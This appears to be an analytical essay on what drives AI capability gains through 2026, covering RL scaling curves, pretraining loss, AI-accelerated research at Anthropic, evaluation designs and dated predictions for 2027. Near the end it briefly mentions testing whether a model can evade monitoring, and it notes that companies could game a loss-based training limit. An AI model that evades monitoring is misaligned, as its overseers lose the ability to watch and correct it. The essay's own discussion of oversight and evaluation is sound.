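At Epoch AI's growth rates, RL compute would rise from 10% of pretraining compute to match it in about five months, which OpenAI would have reached around the middle of 2025. Outsiders can't confirm that date. Estimates differ even for DeepSeek's open model R1-Zero. Epoch AI puts its RL compute at 20% of pretraining compute, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3.75%.

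The years of catching up brought a smaller acceleration than some people had expected. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that large increases in RL had produced no very large jumps. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. But the best ECI score kept rising by about 14 points a year into 2026, so any slowdown in RL compute hadn't visibly slowed progress. Better base models may have compensated.

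More RL on the same model and problems also runs into a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues describe it with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made two thirds of that gain at twice C_mid, 80% at four times and 89% at eight times.

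The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. The estimated ceiling for that recipe was about 61%.

However, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised this ceiling from 52% to 61% in one version of the recipe. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it, and a larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the small model's RL compute. The plateau therefore applies to a fixed model, recipe and set of problems, and a company can change all three.

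Predicting when a training run will level off is harder outside the material it trains on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They fitted an S-shaped curve and a logarithmic curve to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the math-only run stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the mixed run leveled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but not for programming and planning. So a developer may see steady gains and still not know whether a plateau is close.

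Ivanov offers a rough estimate of how much everything after pretraining can still add. Among open reasoning models, the ECI score at a given base-model perplexity rose 52% as fast as the open frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same share applied to the overall frontier's 14 points a year, work outside pretraining would add about 7 points a year, with a range of 5 to 10. Ivanov isn't sure that the result transfers to closed models. Open developers can also train on closed models' answers, so some of the gain may come from other companies' better base models.

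### Pretraining and the next range of loss

Pachocki can't say which transformative capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as adding that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. According to overfeed.news, he also thinks an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

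Loss could soon reach the range of 0.68 to 0.70. Suppose OpenAI's best base model had a loss of 0.76 in October 2026, when the company published most of its mathematical results. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured after February 2026, loss would reach 0.70 in March 2027 and 0.68 in April. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, so the average fall since 2022 would be about 0.06 a year. At that rate, loss would reach 0.70 around October 2027 and 0.68 early in 2028. At the rate before 2026, it would take until 2029 or 2030.

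The fast rate is based on only a few models, and loss can't fall in a straight line forever, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. If the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the loss that could still be removed. Nobody knows where the floor is, and Pachocki lists this among the problems with his own proposal. gw's backlog explanation also implies a slowdown.

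The range also applies only to OpenAI's measurement. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token, so an Anthropic model could reach 0.70 sooner without being any better.

Pretraining will therefore probably keep improving over the next year, but repeating the 2026 acceleration would require either new ideas or much more compute. Pachocki's forecast draws on research that outsiders can't see. It is also about loss, and although loss improved faster in 2026, the public ECI didn't accelerate to match.

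### Data, environments and tasks that can be checked

RL runs out of useful problems as a model improves, because the model learns nothing more from those it always solves. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. To keep making gains with RL, a company therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks and ways to grade them.

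Money is unlikely to be the main constraint. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has since reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. Even if its annual budget for environments had tripled, it would be less than a tenth of a year's spending at that rate. Public figures on payments to human experts are scarce, but experts' time is harder to scale than money, particularly when a task must be difficult for a frontier model and still have an answer the expert can defend.

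Models can do part of the work of building training environments. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model whose developer used models to generate entire environments, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. This could compound, since a better model can write harder tasks. But a task is useful only if its grader is right, and a model's own grading is least reliable on the hardest tasks.

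How far RL can spread depends on how much work can be checked. Companies are trying to extend checking beyond programs and numerical answers by training reward models to judge quality. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers credited their 2025 gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad to such models and a "universal verifier". This is progress, because Olympiad proofs are harder to grade than numerical answers, but proofs are still either right or wrong, unlike business plans.

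Cheng and colleagues found that skills learned in mathematics carry over unreliably to other fields. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same math training moved scores in opposite directions for a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Adding programming problems improved programming but did not help on all other tasks. If frontier models behave similarly, companies will have to build tasks and graders for each field, and each new field will bring a jump followed by slower gains.

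### Longer answers, scaffolds and images

Cheaper tokens will make longer answers affordable, but halving the price covers only one doubling of length. Near the top of GPT-6 Astra's range, a doubling added about 2 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Users will probably gain more from models that do more with the tokens they already use.

One view is that scaffold designs will converge. Developers can copy a good idea such as a notes file, and newer models need less help, as Fable 5 showed with *Pokémon*. If that continues, most of the remaining gain will go to companies that haven't yet adopted the standard design.

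Epoch AI instead expects better system design to widen the gap between a bare model and the same model inside a good system. One reason to expect this is that models are trained inside their own scaffolds. Fable 5 already benefits more from notes files than Opus 4.8 did.

These views can be reconciled. Scaffolds from different companies may become more alike while each company's model gets better at using its own scaffold. The benefit would then depend increasingly on training rather than on the software, so an outsider who copied the scaffold would get little of the benefit.

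Training on images can still improve performance more on long computer tasks than on simple visual questions. GPT-6.2 Astra already answers such questions fairly reliably, but even Claude Fable 5.1 failed to fully complete most of the long computer tasks.

### AI-assisted research

AI systems that help with research affect all the other sources. They can write code for pretraining experiments, build RL environments, filter data and redesign scaffolds. If they make researchers much faster, a source with diminishing returns could still deliver as much each year as before.

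The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

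Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

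METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the result is more important than it sounds. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as capabilities improving, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already reached that rate.

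Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Capabilities depend on training compute and better methods. If each had supplied half of the old growth, doubling that growth through methods alone would require methods to improve three times as fast. She allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive.

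Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, but the match is weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing. Cotra's estimate also depends on the square root. With the exponent of 0.55 from Tadepalli's model, her range of four to nine becomes 3.5 to 7.4.

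Whether the gain compounds depends on whether AI improves faster than the problems get harder. Suppose that each year's worth of progress at the old pace doubles the work needed for the next. A human workforce that doubles every year can then keep up. At twice that pace, the work needed quadruples each year while the workforce only doubles. If we ignore growth in experiments, the speed-up from AI must then double every year, for example from 10 times to 20 times, just to hold the new pace. If it triples, research accelerates again.

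### Forecasts of a superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's forecasts hardly changed in August.

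In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They calculate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts it five months ahead of their 2025 scenario.

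Better base models may not be necessary. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training today's base models could produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. The large gains from GPT-4o to o3 at nearly equal loss support this view, and AI research includes many tasks with measurable results, such as making a training run faster. But experiments by Khatri and colleagues suggest that RL on a weaker base model takes more compute and reaches lower peak performance. Larsen and colleagues also say it is unclear to what extent further post-training depends on better base models.

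### Reasons for doubt

Readers have to take much of METR's case on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts METR's conclusions but notes that the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that public models alone fit a single jump in progress with Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on evidence from unreleased models.

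The forecasts are sensitive to this. If the acceleration is 1.4-fold instead of twofold and AI causes 80% of it on a log scale, AI is speeding up progress about 1.3 times, not 1.7. According to Mowshowitz, 1.3 is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year. The AI Futures Project's own scorecard, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), also shows slower progress. It found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo revised to about 75% in July 2026. The scorecard puts progress behind the scenario while the November estimate puts it ahead, which is uncomfortable even though they measure different things.

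Growth in research compute could instead explain the faster progress. In Tadepalli's model, quadrupling research compute makes progress about 1.9 times as fast, which matches METR's estimate. This explanation requires research compute to have grown faster after October 2025 than before, because the old pace already included the effect of steady growth. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, but it may not cover all the compute used for experiments.

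The acceleration also concerns well-specified tasks, which RL improves most. Nostalgebraist's explanation, a single boost from large-scale RL, would produce much the same pattern. A pace that doubled once and then held steady isn't yet evidence of compounding. Work that is harder to specify, such as choosing which experiment to run or noticing that a result is wrong for an interesting reason, may improve more slowly.

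Still, even METR's lowest alternative estimate shows some acceleration, and coding agents are an obvious cause. AI assistance will probably keep Anthropic's pace above its old rate through 2027, but a superhuman AI researcher that year is at most a serious possibility. The table gives the expected course of each source to December 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

| Source | Expected course over twelve months | Main bottleneck | Confidence |
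|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Continued gains, probably slower than in 2026 unless new methods arrive | New ideas and compute; unknown floor on loss | Low to medium |
| Reinforcement learning | Diminishing returns on any one set of tasks; further gains from better bases and new tasks | Total training budget; reliable graders | Medium |
| Data and environments | A jump in each newly covered field, then slower gains | Expert time and tasks that are hard to check | Medium |
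| Longer thinking | Diminishing returns, partly offset by cheaper tokens | Cost and waiting time | High |
| Tools and scaffolds | Small gains from new designs, larger ones from joint training | Models' ability to use them | Low to medium |
| Images, sound and video | Good gains on long computer tasks, smaller ones on simple questions | Planning and memory during long tasks | Medium |
| AI-assisted research | Pace stays above the old rate; compounding is possible but unproven | Compute for experiments, research judgment and harder problems | Low |

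## What tests would tell the sources apart within a year?

Anyone who checks these forecasts in December 2027 will mostly find headline scores, and a higher score is consistent with every row of the table. To tell the sources apart, testers have to look at which results rose and which stayed the same.

### The pattern each source predicts

| Source | Expected pattern | What else could produce it |
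|---|---|---|
| Better base model | Loss falls and scores rise in most fields, even without tools | More code in the training data, if both the loss test and the benchmarks lean on code |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores rise first where answers are easy to check, with little change in loss | Mid-training on mathematics and code |
| Longer thinking | Scores rise at high effort but hardly at all within a fixed token budget | A budget that cuts off a model trained to write long answers |
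| Tools and scaffolds | Most of the gain disappears when testers remove the tools | A model trained to depend on tools |
| Better perception | The gain on image problems disappears when accurate text replaces the images | Descriptions that do part of the reasoning |
| Distillation | Followers gain on the leader, whose own pace doesn't change | Methods that spread through papers and job changes |

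Anthropic's published figures can be used to roughly compare pretraining with later training stages. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 had losses of 0.250, 0.248 and 0.237 on Anthropic's code, and scored 169.9, 174.6 and 179.4 on AECI. The score rose by almost the same amount each time, but loss fell more than five times as much from 5.1 to 5.2 as from 5 to 5.1. The gain from 5 to 5.1 therefore looks like the result of post-training. The gain from 5.1 to 5.2 is harder to interpret, because either the later training stages contributed less or a 0.011 fall in loss adds little to the AECI score.

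Ivanov used many more models to separate the two. For 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted the equation

$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + ct$$

where L is the base model's log-perplexity, t is the release date and a, b and c are constants. The estimate for c was 6.9 points a year, with an interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Two models with equally good bases, released a year apart, would therefore differ by about 7 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall.

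Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The kind of text hardly affected the result. That makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve is misleading because its test text is code, though Ivanov tested only open models. The 6.9 points also combine the effects of reinforcement learning, longer thinking and distillation from closed models, so separating those effects requires a different test.

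Distillation is particularly hard to recognize from outside. In the discussion thread *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), the commenter 2001zhaozhao had assumed that Anthropic distilled its smaller models from larger ones. The commenter changed their mind because Kaplan's article puts four Claude models of different sizes on one chart, which seemed to imply that all four had similar reinforcement learning. That chart is weak evidence, and a better test might be to check whether a suspected student model repeats its teacher's unusual mistakes, since a company that found similar methods independently would be less likely to reproduce them.

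### A test that an outside evaluator could run

An evaluator with ordinary paid access could run a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several conditions. Two successive models from one developer would attempt the same fresh problems in four settings, with tools on or off and a budget of 8,000 or 64,000 output tokens. The scores below are invented.

| | No tools, 8,000 tokens | No tools, 64,000 tokens | Tools, 8,000 tokens | Tools, 64,000 tokens |
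|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% | 46% | 60% |
| New model | 45% | 57% | 58% | 74% |
| New model's lead | 5 points | 7 points | 12 points | 14 points |

A launch announcement would report the 14-point lead. The lead is only 5 points without tools and within the short budget, which is the gain in core reasoning. The longer budget adds 2 points, so the new model uses extra tokens slightly better than the old one. Tools add 7, so better tool use is the largest part of the improvement.

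These parts happen to add up exactly. Real results would usually include an extra gain or loss that appears only when a model has both tools and a long budget. The evaluator would have to report it separately or split it between the two using a convention such as Shapley values.

The experiment also guards against mismatched settings. If the developer had tested the old model with 8,000 tokens and the new one with 64,000, both with tools, it would have reported a 28-point gain, half of which the old model could have achieved with the 64,000-token limit.

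None of these comparisons separates a better base model from better reinforcement learning. It would help to draw half the problems from fields where a program can check the answers and half from fields where experts must grade them, as when the problem is to find the flaw in a proposed experiment. If the 5-point gain in core reasoning came from a 9-point rise in the first half and a 1-point rise in the second, reinforcement learning would be the more likely cause. An even rise would suggest a better base model, though less clearly, because companies now train reward models to judge work that programs can't check.

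For problems with images, the evaluator would add runs in which accurate descriptions replace the pictures, along with blind baselines that provide neither.

The most awkward confound is that some models are trained to expect tools, so testing them without tools may overstate how much the tools contribute. An evaluator can't retrain a closed model, but can add worked examples of solving problems without tools to the prompt and see whether the score recovers. The evaluator can also provide the same tools under unfamiliar command names. If the score falls almost as far as it does without tools, much of the apparent benefit depends on the model's familiarity with the usual commands.

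The evaluator should also tell the model its token limit in advance and report unfinished answers separately, because a model that runs out of tokens hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. A new tokenizer can change how much text fits into 8,000 tokens. Counting the tokens each model uses for the same ordinary text would give a rough conversion factor.

The problems have to be newer than both models' training data, since contamination would usually favor the newer model. They should also be moderately difficult for these models, which is getting harder to arrange. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that models were already saturating METR's time-horizon tasks early in the year. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress is becoming harder to measure.

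The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. It would be safer to gauge difficulty by trying the problems on a third model first, since picking only problems that the old model had failed would bias the test against it.

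### How many problems it takes

Suppose the old model solves 50% of problems of a certain kind and the new one solves 55%. An evaluator would like an 80% chance of detecting that improvement (the test's power) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally good. If each model gets its own set of problems, the number needed per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

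where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives about 1,560. A slightly more exact version gives 1,565, so roughly 1,570 problems per model is a sensible target.

Few tests are that large. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyzes METR's time-horizon data, which covers 228 tasks. With that many problems per model, this kind of comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

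Giving both models the same problems makes the test more efficient. Some problems are easy for both models and some are too hard for both, and neither kind helps to tell them apart. When the models attempt different sets, one may simply get an easier set. With shared problems that can't happen, and only the disagreements matter. If d is the share of problems that exactly one model solves, then

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[d-(p_2-p_1)^2\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

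| Problems on which the models agree | Shared problems needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (no relationship between their successes) | 1,560 |
| 70% | 930 |
| 80% | 620 |
| 90% | 310 |

Even in the worst of these cases, one shared set of 1,560 problems replaces two separate sets of that size. Agreement of 80% is realistic for some comparisons. Guo and colleagues ran the small agent DeepEyesV2 with and without tools, and it was right both times or wrong both times on 81% of the problems.

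Running each problem several times also reduces noise, but five runs of 314 problems reduce it less than one run of 1,570 different problems, because a model that lacks the knowledge a problem requires will probably fail all five runs. Close variants of one question have the same limitation.

Testing whether tools help the new model more than the old one takes a larger sample, because the evaluator is comparing two differences, each with its own noise. With 80% agreement and 1,600 problems, the experiment could reliably detect an extra benefit of about 4.4 points, so it would probably detect the 7-point tool effect in the invented table. Detecting the 2-point effect of the longer budget would take almost 8,000 problems.

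Good new problems would cost far more than computation. If an expert charged $500 to write and check each of the 1,600 problems (an assumed price), the set would cost $800,000, and the evaluator couldn't safely reuse it after the next models had trained on it. Testing all the problems under eight conditions would take 12,800 runs and at most 461 million output tokens. The rough estimates by Leech and colleagues imply $50 to $100 per million tokens, or $23,000 to $46,000 in total.

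### What only developers can supply

The factorial test can show that core reasoning improved, but not which stage of training improved it. To identify the stage, outsiders need figures that companies mostly keep private.

The most useful test would be base-model loss on a shared dataset. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each lab now scores its model on its own code. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. If those figures were comparable, Claude would give the correct next token an average probability of 79% and Astra would give it 47%. Yet the two models are only 3 points apart on AECI, and even that comparison is tilted in Claude's favor because Anthropic tested it in its best internal configuration.

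A shared test would also have to measure loss per character instead of per token, so that differences between tokenizers don't distort the comparison. The test text should be newer than all the models' training data. Mowshowitz would accept figures that can't yet be compared between companies, because the trend within each family of models matters most at first.

Companies could also let evaluators test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Useful checkpoints would include those saved after pretraining, after mid-training, and before and after reinforcement learning. Evaluators could run both the pass@k and factorial tests on them. Better still, a developer could apply the same reinforcement-learning recipe to two base models, which would supply the combination missing from the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3.

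Reporting compute by stage would show how much compute each gain took. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the GPU-hours and type of every workload and publish a summary. They don't think basic logging would withstand serious attempts to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Their plan is meant to verify a slowdown, so it mainly separates capabilities research from other uses. To explain progress, the summary would need separate entries for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, including the compute used to train any teacher model. Davidson wants companies to also report how their newest methods perform when limited to the previous year's training compute.

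Curves of score against output tokens for each new model are the easiest thing to publish, and they would directly test METR's idea that models differ in how well they use extra tokens.

Kaplan wants companies to combine several measures, though to pace AI development rather than to explain it. According to 机器之心, he would keep loss as an early warning and add a broad capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. With just the loss and index score for every model, researchers could separate many base-model gains from later ones.

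Kaplan also explains why loss shouldn't be the only measure. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train partly on a different objective. Its loss would look worse, but the finished model might be just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To make a model look weak on a capability index, it would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results, which auditors could more easily discover.

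Kaplan relies on embedded evaluators for independent checks. These are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test models before release. Companies committed to such access in September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which warns that this access may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. Apollo Research wants evaluators to try to verify or refute specific safety claims. They could test a claim such as "most of this year's gain came from reinforcement learning" in the same way.

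Evaluators embedded in AI companies could run some tests that outsiders can't. Companies often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so an outsider may know how many tokens the model used but not whether it used them for one long attempt or several short ones. Companies also withhold base models, which have had no safety training and would help competitors. An embedded evaluator could test these models inside the company and publish only the scores.

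Evaluators who get access may not be able to publish everything they learn, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Base models are also awkward to test, because their scores depend partly on how many worked examples the evaluator puts in the prompt.

### Five predictions for 2027

| Prediction | Deadline | Result that would count against it | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
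| OpenAI reports a base model with a loss of 0.70 or lower on its current test text | September 30, 2027 | Its lowest reported loss is above 0.70 | Author's own, 75% |
| Anthropic's best model, released or not, scores at least 205 on the current AECI scale | November 30, 2027 | The best score is below 205 | Author's own, 75% |
| A new flagship keeps at least a third of its full lead over its predecessor when both work without tools and within the same short token budget | June 30, 2027 | It keeps less than a third in a test of adequate size | Author's own, 70% |
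| Repeating Ivanov's analysis with 2027 models added gives a gain of 4.8 to 9.0 points a year at fixed perplexity | December 31, 2027 | The estimate falls outside that range | Author's own, 65% |
| A company has a superhuman AI researcher | December 31, 2027 | The best human researchers without AI would still make faster progress than AI researchers alone | AI Futures Project, "likely" |

If nobody publishes the necessary figures, a prediction stays unresolved.

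机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached a loss of 0.732 in November, closer to 0.70 than any model the company has released. Loss would reach 0.70 around February at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, or around June at the average rate since GPT-3.5. The September deadline therefore allows for the slowdown that gw's backlog explanation implies. Reaching 0.70 wouldn't by itself show whether the new capabilities Pachocki expects at that loss have appeared.

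The AECI prediction is the best test of whether Anthropic's faster pace will last. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates of AECI gains as 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after it. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November 2026, so a year at the old pace would bring it to about 202 and a year at the newer pace to about 215. A score near 202 would suggest that the faster pace was temporary. A score near 215 would fit nostalgebraist's single lasting speed-up and steady help from AI equally well. A score far above 215 would be evidence of compounding.

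Small changes in the starting point can distort these slopes. When Anthropic put the break at Opus 4.6 instead, the later rate was 67.4 points a year. A more basic problem, according to Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. Equal gains on AECI in 2026 and 2027 might therefore not represent equal progress.

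The prediction about flagships is based on results like GPT-6 Astra's, which came within two points of its predecessor's best score without reasoning. It is also the prediction most sensitive to noise. If the full lead is 15 points, the dividing line is a 5-point gain in core reasoning, and noise in a test with only a few hundred problems could easily put the result on the wrong side of that line.

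In Ivanov's analysis, an estimate below 4.8 would suggest that open developers are gaining less from post-training, and one above 9.0 would suggest that they are gaining more. Ivanov has published the code, so others can repeat the analysis, but they will need text newer than the 2027 models' training data.

No company is likely to make its best researchers work without AI for a year to settle the last prediction, so evaluators would have to rely on indirect evidence. In Seth Lifland's thread, the commenter ptd estimates that the milestone will arrive between August and October 2027, assuming Anthropic keeps gaining about 2 points a month. The estimate also assumes that a fixed score corresponds to a superhuman researcher, which nobody has tested.

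Deliberate pauses could spoil several of these tests. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If companies adopt a limit on loss, OpenAI might stop above 0.70 by choice, and the missed deadline would not show whether pretraining could still yield improvements.
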